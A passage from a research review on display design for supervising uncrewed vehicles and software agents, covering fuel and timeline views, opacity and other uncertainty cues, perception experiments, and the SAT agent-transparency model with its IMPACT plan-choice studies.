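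After the link fails, the aircraft's position is only a prediction, which becomes less certain with time. If the wind along the route could be 10 knots stronger or weaker than forecast, the estimated position could be wrong by about 1.7 nautical miles in either direction after 10 minutes, and by 5 after 30 minutes. A single symbol moving along the line would hide this uncertainty. A designer could instead draw a bar that grows longer with time, although it would still be wrong if a fault had stopped the aircraft from following its instructions.

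### Fuel blocks and task windows

Kilgore and Voshell also recommend showing each reading in context, next to its normal range, its limits and the other quantities that affect it. An engine temperature is more useful if the operator can see that it is rising fast. For fuel, the context includes the work still to do and the reserve that safety rules require.

Their fuel display is a stack of squares that represents a full tank. Shaded squares show the fuel on board, divided into the amount each leg of the mission will use and the amount left at the end. A red line marks the required reserve.

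For example, suppose a tank contains 16 squares of fuel. The three remaining legs need 4, 5 and 3, which leaves 4, one more than the required reserve of 3. A new task that needs 3 squares would leave only 1, so two squares turn red. The operator might then save one square by flying the first leg higher and another by flying the third leg more slowly. As the operator adjusts the plan in a linked view, the fuel display shows whether the savings are enough. Here they restore the reserve exactly, with nothing to spare if the wind is worse than forecast. The squares show only one estimate for each leg, so the operator cannot see how likely that is.

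Slowing down to save fuel may make a vehicle late for its next task. A separate timeline shows each vehicle's tasks against the periods in which they are still worth doing. In Kilgore and Voshell's example, vehicle A can take on a new task and still finish its main one within the allowed period, though later than planned. If vehicle C takes the new task, C's main task falls outside the allowed period. This also disrupts vehicle B, which has a coordinated task at about the same time. The vehicle with the largest and most solid icon on the map can therefore be the wrong one to send. The design links the two views because the operator needs to see the timeline while choosing among vehicles on the map.

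In *An Ecological Approach to the Supervisory Control of UAV Swarms*, Fuchs, Borst and colleagues tested a comparable energy display with ten people who supervised four simulated drones surveying a town. A column for each drone showed its battery charge and the charge expected at each waypoint. On the map, a waypoint turned yellow if the drone could reach it but not get home, and red if the drone could not reach it. Light shading marked the ground the drones would cover, with a gap where a drone would run out of power.

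Participants noticed the red lines and waypoints more readily than the gaps in the shading, so operators may miss a problem that a display shows by making something fainter. Participants also tended to solve problems without looking for the cause. In one scenario, only one person noticed that the wind was unusually strong. The designers had meant that scenario to be unsolvable, but six of the ten participants solved it by changing which drones flew which parts of the pattern.

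Participants most often complained that they could not tell which waypoints belonged to which drone. The designers had used colour to show energy, so it could not also identify the drones. The experiment did not compare the display with another, so it shows that people could use it but not that it improved their performance. A follow-up, *Ecological Interface for Collaboration of Multiple UAVs in Remote Areas* (2016), reported that participants failed to avoid separation conflicts and lost communications. Some of its graphics also cluttered the screen when there were many drones.

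### Warnings that grow and reminders that move

Kilgore and Voshell make an event's marker more salient as the event approaches, so that distant events don't crowd the screen. In their example, the operator has to confirm an alternative emergency landing site before an aircraft flies out of range of its main one. While the boundary is far off, the marker is a thin green line across the planned route. The line grows as the aircraft gets closer, and the display gradually adds the type of alert and the recommended alternative site.

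A designer could keep the line 2 pixels wide until 20 minutes before the boundary, then widen it steadily to 12 pixels at 2 minutes. The type of alert might appear at 10 minutes and the recommended site at 5. Time is a better basis than distance because an aircraft 8 nautical miles from the boundary has 2 minutes left at 240 knots but 16 minutes at 30 knots.

The marker will stand out less if several vehicles approach boundaries at once. An operator looking at another part of the screen may also miss a line that widens slowly, so the last stage may need a sound as well.

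Operators also have to remember tasks that no designer could have planned for. Kilgore and Voshell found that operators often think of these tasks in relation to events, such as checking the fuel five minutes before reaching the search area. Most displays do not store relative times, so operators work out the clock time and write it on a sticky note. If the aircraft should arrive at 13:50, they write 13:45. But if a headwind delays the aircraft by 30 minutes, the time on the note will be half an hour early.

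In the proposed display, the operator pins the reminder to the event by clicking on the timeline. When the expected arrival moves to 14:20, the reminder moves to 14:15. The operator can also attach reminders to waypoints, routes or a chosen distance from a point on the map. A planner that can change the route may remove the event. For example, if the new route no longer crosses a marked airspace, a reminder pinned to that crossing will never appear. The display should therefore alert the operator when a change of plan removes an event with a reminder.

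### The Southampton proposal for underwater vehicles

Fay, Roberts and Stanton at the University of Southampton made a simpler proposal for the UK Ministry of Defence in *Exploring Ecological Interface Design for Future ROV Capabilities*. It covers remotely operated vehicles (ROVs), which are tethered to a ship and steered continuously by an operator. The design is therefore more about a vehicle's limits than an agent's decisions.

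The paper compares two versions of a map on which an ROV is heading for an area of interest. The first shows the ROV's remaining fuel as text in a corner. The second shows it on a meter and draws a circle around the ROV to mark how far it can go, so an operator can see at once whether the area of interest is within reach. Zou and Borst (2026), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, suggest that a reachable area may be more intuitive than a battery symbol for planning a path, because the operator only has to check that the path stays inside it.

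A circle centred on the vehicle shows its range accurately only in still water. Fuchs and colleagues give a correction for wind that also works for a steady current. The circle's radius is the vehicle's speed multiplied by the time its energy will last, and the centre moves downstream by the current's speed multiplied by that time. A vehicle travelling at 3 knots with two hours of energy can go 6 nautical miles in any direction in still water. In a 1-knot current flowing east, it can go 8 nautical miles east but only 4 west.

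These are one-way distances. If the vehicle has to return, the same energy takes it 3 miles out in still water but only about 2.7 miles east in the current, because it must come back against the flow. The display should show whether a range circle includes the return trip. Tether length also limits an ROV's range, but the Southampton map does not show this limit.

Fay and colleagues also want the map to show why the software chose a route, for example by highlighting the weak currents that let the vehicle save fuel. Kilgore and Voshell's icons serve the same purpose, but their designs also compare several vehicles and show how a change to one affects another. Neither paper shows how uncertain the currents, winds or fuel estimates are. Fay and colleagues hypothesize that their design would lower workload, but they report no test with users.

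### Have the displays worked?

Kilgore and Voshell's paper shows that such displays are feasible and gives good reasons to think they might help, but it reports no controlled evaluation. The designers consulted experts and potential users, but they do not say how many took part or whether anyone judged plans faster or more accurately with the displays. They were planning a formal evaluation when the paper appeared.

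The Navy kept funding the work, and Charles River Analytics announced a follow-on contract worth close to $750,000. On its project page, the company says the tools reduce workload and will reduce training needs. It cites feedback from representative users but gives no data. Kilgore and Voshell do not appear to have published a controlled evaluation since.

Other researchers evaluated a task manager for uncrewed vehicles and found that operators needed to see important task details without opening more windows (*Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*). This finding gives some support to Kilgore and Voshell's criticism of pop-up windows, but it does not show that size and opacity are the best replacement.

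*Utility of Automation Function Transparency and Usability in Supervisory Control* (Kaber, 2018) reports an experiment on drone control station features based on Kilgore and Voshell's general strategies and related advice from other researchers. The 48 participants, who had never supervised drones, each trained on one of three versions of the station and used it for four simulated missions. The baseline version resembled a commercially available station and showed normal ranges beside system readings. A degraded version removed the ranges, the waypoint numbers and the alarm priorities. An enhanced version added alert icons, colour-coded alarms with highlighted solutions, and tools that measured coordinates and distances automatically.

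| Average result | Enhanced | Baseline | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings detected | 95.1% | 91.7% | 81.0% |
| Time to detect a warning | 4.1 seconds | 9.8 seconds | 9.7 seconds |
| Time to put alarms in order of priority | 7.8 seconds | 11.3 seconds | 17.5 seconds |
| Correct answers about the drone and mission | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX score) | 37 | 44 | 49 |

Participants with the baseline version detected significantly more warnings than those with the degraded one, which supports showing readings beside their normal ranges. Participants with the enhanced version were much faster still, but software detected the abnormal readings for them. Similarly, the average error in reporting a target's coordinates fell from about 90 metres to zero with a tool that read them automatically. These gains may come more from the added automation than from a clearer picture of the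 system. The questions about the mission also included some about the interface itself, such as how many "Delete" options a menu contained.

Kaber did not test icon size, icon opacity, growing boundary markers or reminders pinned to events. The automated aids were always right, so the experiment could not measure whether a clearer display helps operators reject bad advice.

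## Perception experiments: opacity, blur and other signs of uncertainty

Kilgore and Voshell's icons help only if operators can read size and opacity correctly at a glance. Mapmakers and human-factors researchers have tested opacity, blur and similar signs in simpler settings, where people rate symbols, identify contacts on a mock radar screen or decide whether to flee a fire. Few participants supervised vehicles professionally, so these experiments are better evidence of how people read the signs than of how operators would use them to supervise vehicles.

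### Which signs look uncertain

In *Visual Semiotics & Uncertainty Visualization*, MacEachren, Roth and colleagues (2012) asked 72 people who studied or worked with digital mapping to rate sets of three symbols that ran from certain to uncertain. Participants rated each set from 1 (an illogical way to show uncertainty) to 7 (a logical way). In the first part of the study, each set varied a single visual property. Participants rated each property in both directions, for example once with the smallest symbol as the uncertain one and once with the largest.

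| Property | Average rating | Direction that participants found logical |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzziness, location, lightness | Above 5 | Blurrier, farther from the centre or lighter means less certain |
| Arrangement, size, opacity | 4 to 5 | More disordered, smaller or more obscured means less certain |
| Saturation, hue, orientation, shape | Below 4 | Neither direction rated well |

Fuzziness and location did best, each with a most common rating of 7. Location is hard to use on a chart, though, because an icon's position already shows where the vessel is. The rating for size matters for icons that shrink as arrival time grows, since an operator might read a small icon as a sign of uncertainty.

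Saturation, or how vivid a colour is, received a low rating even though mapmakers had often recommended it for showing uncertainty. *Transparent Risks* (Matzen, Howell and colleagues, 2024) later tested a palette that used duller colours for vaguer information about wildfires. Participants made much the same decisions with it as with ordinary colours.

The raters knew maps, and the screen had already shown them which end of each set was uncertain. Their ratings show what seemed logical to them, not whether an operator would guess the meaning unaided or act on it correctly.

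### Degraded icons for radar contacts

Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, used degraded or blended icons to show doubt about whether a radar contact was hostile or friendly. They first checked that people could sort, order and rank icons from five sets. They then put three of the sets on a simulated radar screen and asked participants to identify each contact as hostile or friendly. The three displays showed degraded icons with printed probabilities, intact icons with printed probabilities, and degraded icons alone.

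Participants who saw only the degraded icons did better than the others on some measures and equally well on the rest. People could therefore use a degraded icon as a rough probability, and showing the exact probability beside it did not improve their performance.

Bisantz, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, tested opacity in a missile-defence game. Objects moved towards a city, and participants had to decide whether to destroy each one before it arrived. Some were missiles and others were harmless birds or planes. The researchers compared three ways of drawing an object and a fourth condition in which participants could switch among them. Half-certain objects look quite different in the three versions. Suppose an object has a 30% chance of being a missile and a 70% chance of being a bird, and that opacity simply equals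 probability:

| Display | What the participant sees |
|---|---|
| Most likely identity, always solid | A solid bird |
| Most likely identity, with opacity showing certainty | A bird at 0.7 opacity |
| Chance of being a missile, shown by opacity | A missile at 0.3 opacity |

In the second display, a faint icon means that the software is unsure, while in the third it means that the object is probably harmless. An operator who confused the two could make a serious mistake, so a display should use only one of these meanings at a time and label it.

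Participants scored highest when they could switch displays, and printed probabilities made little difference. When they had probabilities in either form, they attacked objects that were farther from the city and less likely to be missiles. Attacking earlier protects the city better but also means shooting at more birds and planes, so whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

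### Finding one icon among many

In these tasks people mostly judged objects they were already looking at, but on a busy chart an operator has to find the right icon first. People find one red icon among grey ones about as quickly when there are forty icons as when there are ten. Psychologists call this preattentive search, and it works best when the target differs from everything else in one simple property, such as colour or size.

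A target usually doesn't stand out at a glance when only a combination of properties distinguishes it. Suppose a chart has red and grey icons, some solid and some faint, and the operator needs the only one that is both red and faint. Neither property singles it out, so the operator has to check icons more or less one by one. If each check took 50 milliseconds and the operator found the target halfway through on average, the search would take a quarter of a second with ten icons and one second with forty. A designer who expects operators to search for a particular condition, such as an unidentified contact on a collision course, should therefore give that condition a single sign of its own.

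MacEachren and colleagues expected simple symbols to be quicker to read than pictures. In their second experiment, 30 people compared two areas of a map, each with nine symbols, and chose the less certain area. They averaged 3.1 seconds with geometric symbols and 3.8 seconds with pictorial ones, such as hourglasses and smiley faces. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two types. Participants were not significantly faster or more accurate with blur than with lightness.

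Visual properties of the same icon can also interfere with each other. People can usually judge an icon's size without paying attention to its hue, so a designer can use size and hue for different variables. Lightness and saturation are much harder to judge separately, because people tend to see them as one overall colour. Blur softens an icon's edge, which makes its size harder to judge, and a small icon may have too few pixels to show blur at all.

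Layered encodings, which place several variables on one icon, should use properties that people can read independently. MacEachren and colleagues tested symbols that showed only uncertainty. They left open how best to combine uncertainty with other data in one symbol, and whether their symbols would still work at smaller sizes. Rules for layered icons are therefore partly inferred from experiments that tested one property at a time.

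### The same opacity by day and by night

Opacity is particularly hard to separate from other properties because its appearance depends on the background. Software draws a see-through icon by mixing two colours:

displayed colour = opacity × icon colour + (1 − opacity) × background colour

This formula applies separately to red, green and blue. A shade of grey needs only one number, from 0 for black to 255 for white. At half opacity, an icon with a grey level of 160 appears as 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 240 = 200 on a light day chart with a grey level of 240, and as 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 40 = 100 on a dark night chart with a grey level of 40.

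Web designers use a contrast ratio to compare how visible icons are against their backgrounds. They convert the grey levels of the icon and its background to the amount of light the screen emits, on a scale from 0 to 1, add 0.05 to each amount and divide the larger by the smaller. A ratio of 1 means that the icon is invisible.

| | Day chart (240) | Night chart (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Grey level of the solid icon | 160 | 160 |
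| Contrast of the solid icon | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| Grey level at half opacity | 200 | 100 |
| Contrast at half opacity | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The half-opaque icon has more contrast at night than the solid icon has by day. The designer would have to lower its opacity at night to about 0.22 to match its daytime contrast. An operator who learned what "half faded" looks like on one chart could misread the other.

The formula also shows that a faded icon can look identical to one drawn in a different colour. On the day chart, the half-opaque icon has the same grey level as a solid icon drawn at 200. People can tell that an icon is see-through only if something visible lies beneath it, and MacEachren and colleagues had to allow for this when they designed their symbols. Designers should therefore not use opacity for one variable and lightness for another on the same icon.

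For opacity, participants preferred the version in which "more obscured" meant less certain, as if fog were covering something. A fading icon does the opposite, hiding less of what is beneath it as certainty falls. On a plain light chart it also looks lighter as it fades, which participants did find a logical sign of uncertainty, but on a night chart it gets darker. The ratings therefore give some support for fading icons on light charts, but not on night charts.

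A similar problem arises when a contact moves from deep water, shown in a pale tint, to shallows, shown in a darker one. Its icon changes shade even though the software's estimate of uncertainty has not changed. A designer could avoid this by putting a small patch of fixed colour behind every icon, though the patches would cover some of the chart.

### Faint colours and underrated risks

Matzen and colleagues tested whether such differences in appearance affect decisions. Online participants imagined living in a cabin near a wildfire. On each trial, they saw the chance that the fire would reach the cabin, either as text or as coloured bands on a map with a legend, and chose to stay or evacuate. They earned 5 cents for each correct decision, paid 2 cents to evacuate and lost 10 cents if they stayed and the cabin burned. Under these rules, they would earn most by evacuating whenever the chance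 was 40% or higher.

In the first experiment, 96 people saw maps that showed three, six or nine bands of risk by hue, by a colour gradient with contour lines, or by the opacity of a single colour. Participants evacuated significantly less often with opacity than with any other type of map when the risk was between 40% and 60% on nine-band maps, or between 40% and 55% on six-band maps. The faint colours therefore led people to stay when leaving was the better choice.

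In the first experiment, participants evacuated less often with opacity than with text or ordinary hues in the middle band, but a second experiment with 72 people found no significant difference between the displays when there were three bands. It also compared blue with orange, in case blue seemed too cool a colour for fire, but the choice made little difference.

In a third experiment, with 80 people, Matzen and colleagues drew black borders around the bands in case people had been unable to see where one faint band ended and the next began. Evacuation rates rose slightly, but not significantly. At risks between 30% and 50%, the rates with nine bands were still significantly lower than with the standard contour maps.

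*Transparent Risks Revisited* (Matzen, 2025) traced much of the effect to a tendency to read darker colours as "more". One experiment shuffled the colours so that light and dark bands alternated, which made neighbouring bands easy to tell apart. The legend always gave the correct figures, but the 60 participants were still more likely to evacuate when their cabin was in a dark band, sometimes even when a lighter band carried a higher risk.

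Another 60 people saw the same colours on a dark map. The bias was weaker, with significant differences only in the middle bands, and these participants chose to evacuate for light bands more often than those who saw the light map. The background therefore affects decisions as well as contrast, although Matzen could not control the brightness of participants' screens. Designers should test a ship's day and night displays separately.

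### How many steps, and when to add a second sign

None of these experiments measured how many opacity levels people can tell apart on a small icon, but the blending formula gives some idea of the difficulty. If a designer uses nine steps from 0.2 to 1.0 for the grey icon on the day chart, the two faintest have grey levels of 224 and 216, and contrasts of only 1.16 and 1.25. Three steps of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 have contrasts of about 1.3, 1.6 and 2.3, which are easier to distinguish. Three levels seems a sensible limit for icons on a chart, since MacEachren and colleagues also used three and the wildfire maps caused the least trouble with three.

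However, dividing probabilities into coarse steps loses information. In *Displaying uncertainty*, Bisantz, Marsiglio and Munch (2005) had people buy simulated stocks whose profitability was uncertain. Across three experiments, they varied the number of probability steps and the display format (blurred and coloured icons, words, numbers and combinations of these). Participants did better with finer steps, while the format made little difference.

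This result does not contradict the wildfire experiments, because people can benefit from finer information even if opacity conveys it poorly. A designer could use three levels of opacity to mark a contact's identity as doubtful, probable or confirmed, and show the probability as a number when the operator selects the contact.

A second sign is worth adding when neighbouring steps call for different actions. If an operator must request another sensor reading whenever the chance of a correct identification falls below 60%, a question mark that appears at 60% is safer than a slight change of opacity. A second sign is also worth adding when an icon will cross backgrounds of different shades. It can repeat the meaning of the first sign, which makes that meaning easier to read without giving the operator another variable to learn.

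### Does fading hide what needs checking?

The main objection to fading is that it can hide an urgent contact. Suppose the software identifies a contact four miles astern as a fishing boat with 95% confidence, but identifies a contact half a mile ahead with only 50% confidence. If opacity represents confidence, the fishing boat looks almost solid while the contact ahead is half faded. Yet a closer look at the contact ahead is more likely to change the ship's course than another look at the fishing boat.

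The wildfire results support this objection indirectly. Those maps used opacity to show the size of the risk, not uncertainty about it, and participants treated faint areas as safer than the legend indicated. An operator who read a faint contact the same way would take a lack of information about it as a sign that it was safe.

The missile game offers some counterevidence, since participants who saw graphical or numerical probabilities were willing to attack objects that were less likely to be missiles. But their only task was to judge those objects. An operator ashore may be reading a message about another ship when the faint contact appears, and may never look at it.

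One way to meet the objection is to let opacity show the chance of harm, as in the third display of the missile game, so that a faint icon marks something that is probably safe to ignore. This works where there is one clear danger, but an object with an even chance of being a missile still appears only half opaque.

The designer could instead score both certainty and urgency from 0 to 1 and set opacity to whichever is higher. If the contact ahead scores 0.5 for certainty and 0.9 for urgency, its opacity becomes 0.9 and the operator can see it easily. But a solid icon can then mean either high certainty or high urgency, so the display still needs a separate sign for uncertainty.

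A dashed outline around a solid icon is a simple way to show doubt without making the contact fainter. The evidence for outlines is indirect and mixed. Borders raised evacuation rates only slightly in the 2024 experiments. In the first of Matzen's 2025 experiments, people who saw no borders evacuated on 57% of trials when the low-risk bands were light and 63% when they were dark. With borders, the gap nearly closed, to 60% and 61%. Those borders were solid and surrounded large areas, and dashes on a small icon would be harder to see. A navy that already uses dashes for planned positions would also need a different sign for uncertainty.

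To show uncertainty about a contact's position, the designer can draw a region covering the places where it might be. The region grows with uncertainty, so a less certain contact takes up more of the chart. But the region doesn't show anything about the contact's identity, and large regions may overlap. Its edge can also mislead operators. Matzen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people treat things inside a boundary as different in kind from things outside it, even when they are not, so an operator might consider a course safe because it passes just outside the line.

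Hurricane forecasters face the same problem with the cone they draw around a storm's expected track. *Dynamic Ensemble Visualizations to Support Understanding for Uncertain Trajectories* (Witt and Clegg, 2021) replaced the cone with moving examples of possible paths, which made non-experts think a larger area was at risk. That could counter the false impression that everything outside a sharp edge is safe. On a ship's chart, however, constant movement around one contact would draw attention away from the others. *Visual Analytics and Uncertainty* (MacEachren, 2015) found little evidence up to that time that animation was better than a static display of uncertainty.

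The most direct way to meet the objection is to use separate signs for doubt and urgency. Every contact could stay solid, with a question mark for a doubtful identity and a change of colour for a collision risk. The operator could then search for urgent contacts by colour alone and look at each one to see whether its identity was doubtful. Blur would be riskier than a question mark, despite its high ratings, because a blurred icon also loses contrast at its edges.

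Switching between displays separates the two in time instead. An operator could fade doubtful contacts while reviewing the quality of the data, then make them solid again to look for danger. Results from the missile game support giving operators this control, although MacEachren notes that researchers have rarely tested it. The display should return to solid icons by itself, in case the operator forgets to switch back.

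### Graphics, numbers and words

Whether a graphic is better than a number depends on the judgement the operator has to make. A submarine crew using passive sonar listens without sending out sound, so they can measure a contact's direction but have to estimate its range, course and speed. Several estimates may fit the same data. Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, showed submarine officers the spread of possible estimates either as an area on a map or as a table. Of the 15 officers who completed the experiment, seven taught the skills the task required and eight taught other subjects, such as navigation.

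The officers were more accurate with the area, but the difference was significant only for the eight non-experts, who did almost as well as the experts when they had it. The researchers attribute the gain to reduced mental effort, since people with a table must picture the locations themselves. Experts practise this. Even so, in an eye-tracking pilot study, five very experienced officers spent 66% of their time looking at spatial displays and 27% at tables or text.

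An earlier submarine experiment found a narrower benefit. Kirschenbaum and Arruda (1994), in *Effects of Graphic and Verbal Probability Information on Command Decision Making*, compared a graphic with a verbal description of uncertainty. People estimated range better with the graphic, but only when ocean noise was high and the software modelled the environment properly. Their confidence did not differ reliably between the two formats. The 2014 paper describes this result as a significant improvement in accuracy and omits both conditions.

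Kirschenbaum and colleagues argue that the form of the display should match the variable that matters, using an area for a question of place, something that unfolds in time for a question of time, and a number for a calculation. They cite an experiment by Mahan and others in which people judged when a ship would reach a pier. Under the most difficult conditions, an animation that grew or sped up as uncertainty increased improved performance, whereas spatial and numerical displays of uncertainty did not. This result is an exception to the generally weak evidence for animation.

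Words can also convey uncertainty. In a fourth experiment, Bisantz, Marsiglio and Munch asked people how well different probabilities fitted each word, number or icon. The answers were very similar across people and formats. But people may act differently on the same information in different forms. In the wildfire experiments, they generally evacuated more often after reading a sentence such as "there is a 40–50% chance" than after seeing a map. When the sentence gave a wide range, they seemed to base their decision on the upper figure, whereas on a map they could see whether the cabin was near the safer edge of its band.

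Recent work on AI decision aids shows that coarse graphics can both help and mislead. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) asked 104 people to answer ten customer emails with prewritten replies. An AI system ranked eight replies to each email. Half the group saw a decimal score beside each reply, and the other half saw a traffic light. For two emails, the system ranked a wrong reply first and the right one second.

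| Scores of the wrong and right replies | Traffic lights | Correct with traffic lights | Correct with decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 43 of 51 (84%) | 51 of 53 (96%) |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 45 of 51 (88%) | 35 of 53 (66%) |

In the first case, the red light may have discouraged people from choosing the right reply. In the second, two yellow lights made the replies look equally likely and left the choice to the participant, whereas the decimals made one reply look clearly more likely. The experiment shows that the boundaries between colours matter, but with only two such emails, which may also have differed in difficulty, it cannot show which format is better in general. The two groups did not differ significantly in workload.

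Robots can also show confidence by the way they move. In *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making* (Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues, 2024), 60 online raters watched videos of a robot arm packing boxes of pills that might be defective. The robot showed its confidence that a box was sound in one of six ways, and the raters judged whether that confidence was low, high or 100%. They were right 79% of the time with an array of 100 small icons, some of them lit, 77% with a bar, 71% with a gauge, and 67% when the robot hesitated before lifting a box and then carried it slowly.

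Confidence levels close to 100% were the hardest to read. At 98% confidence, the share of correct answers fell to 20% with the bar and 30% with the gauge, but stayed at 80% with the icon array. A bar that is 98% full looks full, while two unlit icons can be seen individually. An operator who needs to distinguish 98% from 100% should therefore have countable marks or a number.

The researchers then used the icon array and the hesitating movements with 36 people who worked beside the robot. After ten boxes at 100% confidence, the icon array group estimated the robot's average confidence at 76%, compared with 88% for the movement group. The survey asked for the robot's average "uncertainty", although the display showed confidence, so some people may have reversed the scale. An operator could make the same mistake with a chart label that reads "20%" if it isn't marked as confidence or uncertainty.

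Operators may also need to tell an agent how unsure they are themselves, for example about where a missing vessel might be. *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2025) compared three ways of telling a robot where an object was likely to be. People found it easier and quicker to rank possible locations than to set exact probabilities with sliders. Painting a heat map was the least accurate method, though a case study suggested that the inaccuracy would not necessarily harm the robot's work.

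*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) reports the best situation awareness with numerical probability labels that were always visible, so people did not have to point at an item to read its probability. The study had few users and only two alternative designs. Permanent labels for forty contacts would cover much of a chart, so a designer might show them only for contacts that are close, urgent or near a threshold for action.

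## Experiments on showing an agent's plans, reasons and uncertainty

The perception experiments mostly tested one sign at a time on people who had no agent to supervise. Starting in 2014, researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and their partners tested whole displays, which participants used to check plans for uncrewed vehicles or to monitor a robot moving with a squad of soldiers. These displays drew uncertain items faintly, so the experiments are the closest evidence on using opacity to show an agent's uncertainty, although none tested opacity by itself.

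### The SAT model

The experiments all use the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues published in 2014. It sorts what an operator needs to know about an agent into three levels. The examples in this table are invented.

| Level | What the display shows | Example: a robot carrying supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | The robot is taking the northern track to the rally point |
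| 2 | Its reasons, and the limits and possibilities it considered | The southern track is within range of enemy mortars |
| 3 | Its predicted results, their likelihood and any uncertainty about them | It expects to arrive with 30% of its battery, but mud could use up more |

The three SAT levels describe what a display should reveal about an agent. They mirror Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which describe a person's knowledge of a whole situation. The model also draws on a framework for building software agents from beliefs about the world, desires, and intentions the agent has committed to. Its other main source is John Lee's research on trust. Lee argues that operators need to know an agent's purpose, its process (how it works and whether that suits the task) and its performance.

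In Endsley's model, each level of situation awareness builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues think the levels of transparency need not do so. An operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its likely result (levels 1 and 3), without the reasons. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of the research programme, describes the levels as independent.

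The main experiments nevertheless showed participants level 1, then levels 1 and 2, then all three, but never levels 1 and 3 without level 2. The results therefore cannot show whether operators need the reasons given at level 2. Each higher condition also put more information on the screen, so it is hard to tell whether an improvement came from the kind of information or the amount.

The levels also overlap. Chen and colleagues list an agent's past performance under both level 2 and level 3. They place Kilgore and Voshell's use of opacity to show sensor fit at level 2, but opacity that marks an uncertain prediction belongs to level 3. A designer can use the model as a checklist of what information to include, but the model does not specify how to display it.

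Uncertainty was originally part of level 3, because predictions depend on facts that the agent may not know. Later experiments tested it as a separate condition, labelled U. An operator may benefit from seeing an arrival time but not the chance that wind will delay it, or vice versa. In these displays, U mostly marks uncertainty about the environment, such as the unknown state of a road, and does not give the agent's confidence as a percentage.

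Chen and colleagues also reviewed ways to show uncertainty. They suggested ranges as an alternative to single probabilities, and graphics for comparing uncertainties. They advised designers of military displays to show the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people tend to take more risks when a choice is framed as a loss. They also recommended special training, particularly for extreme values, because a rise from 95% to 99% looks slight even though it changes the odds from 19:1 to 99:1.

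The 2018 review extended the model to two-way communication. For example, an agent might report that it planned around three constraints, and an operator who knows that one no longer matters could tell the agent to ignore it. The experiments did not test this, since participants could read the agent's reasons but could not correct them.

### Choosing between two plans

IMPACT, the Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies, was a prototype for defending a coastal military base with uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. An operator called a "play", such as searching a route with certain vehicles, and the software worked out the details. For the experiments, researchers built a simpler version, with a simulated agent, so that university students could learn it quickly.

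Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, gave each participant three blocks of eight missions, with a different display in each block. The participant had two vehicles of each type. In each mission, the agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as a backup. The participant also received information the agent lacked, such as intelligence reports and the commander's intent. In three of the eight missions in each block, this information made plan B the better choice.

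A participant who always accepted plan A would therefore be right in 62.5% of missions. To do better, participants had to notice when outside information undermined the recommendation. Plan B was correct whenever plan A was wrong, so they did not have to devise a better plan themselves. This made the task easier than real supervision, where an operator who rejects a bad plan may replace it with another that is also bad.

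The most basic display showed the plans. The next added the agent's reasons, including a pie chart of the weight it gave to sensor coverage, vehicle speed and vehicle capability. The fullest display added predicted results and made some vehicles translucent to show uncertainty, for example where wind might slow a fast aircraft.

Mercado and colleagues found that performance, trust and perceived usability rose with the level of transparency, while workload and response time did not. However, most of the performance gain seems to have come from showing the agent's reasons. According to Cha and colleagues, adding predictions and translucence to the reasons had minimal further effect on performance but did raise trust. According to the 2018 review, performance was highest with the fullest display. Both accounts can be right if the fullest display had the best average performance but was not reliably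 better than the display one level below it.

The researchers noticed afterwards that participants had also made little use of the map. The map conveyed some of the information through the vehicles' appearance, so the translucent vehicles may have had little chance to influence participants' choices. In addition, the pie charts for the two plans were stacked vertically, and participants had to compare them feature by feature.

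### A separate condition for uncertainty

In the follow-up, students again chose between two plans from an agent that was right in five of eight missions. Each student used three displays. One showed plans and reasons, another added predictions, and the third added uncertainty as well. This separated predictions and uncertainty, which the first experiment had combined. The researchers also redesigned the screen to have three main parts.

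The first part was a pair of maps, one for each plan. Faster vehicles appeared larger, whereas size in Kilgore and Voshell's design shows how soon a vehicle will arrive. A slow vehicle close to the target would therefore be large in their design but small in this one. An icon attached to each vehicle showed how long it would take to reach its goal, and vehicles appeared faded if their capabilities or arrival times were uncertain.

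Below the maps, a chart compared the plans on time, coverage, fuel endurance and general capability. Each factor had a vertical scale with a circle for each plan, placed higher if the plan did better. The scales were arranged from most important on the left to least important on the right, and got narrower in that direction. A hollow circle meant that the agent was unsure of its assessment.

A text box listed the agent's reasons and predictions. In the uncertainty condition, the box also had yellow text stating what information the agent lacked and what it had assumed instead. The yellow text was level with the circle it referred to, so that participants could easily connect the two.

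The explanation shows the operator what to check. Cha and colleagues mention uncertainty about the condition of a road near the east gate. Suppose the agent assumes that the road is open and recommends a plan that uses it. The hollow circle on the time scale shows that the arrival time is doubtful, and the yellow text names the road. A participant who has just read that the road is blocked can see that the agent's assumption is wrong and choose plan B. A faded vehicle alone would show that something was doubtful, but not which report to check.

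Participants chose correctly most often with the fullest display. Workload did not differ significantly, but participants took longer to respond with the fullest display than with the one that showed only plans and reasons.

### Whether uncertainty added anything

With the fullest display, participants accepted significantly more correct plans and rejected significantly more incorrect ones than with the reasons-only display. But the fullest display showed both predictions and uncertainty, and either could have produced the improvement.

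To isolate the effect of showing uncertainty, the researchers would need to compare the display with predictions alone to the display with predictions and uncertainty. The significant differences reported for the follow-up do not include this comparison. Cha and colleagues describe better performance in the uncertainty condition as the experiment's main finding, but the reported differences do not support a claim that strong.

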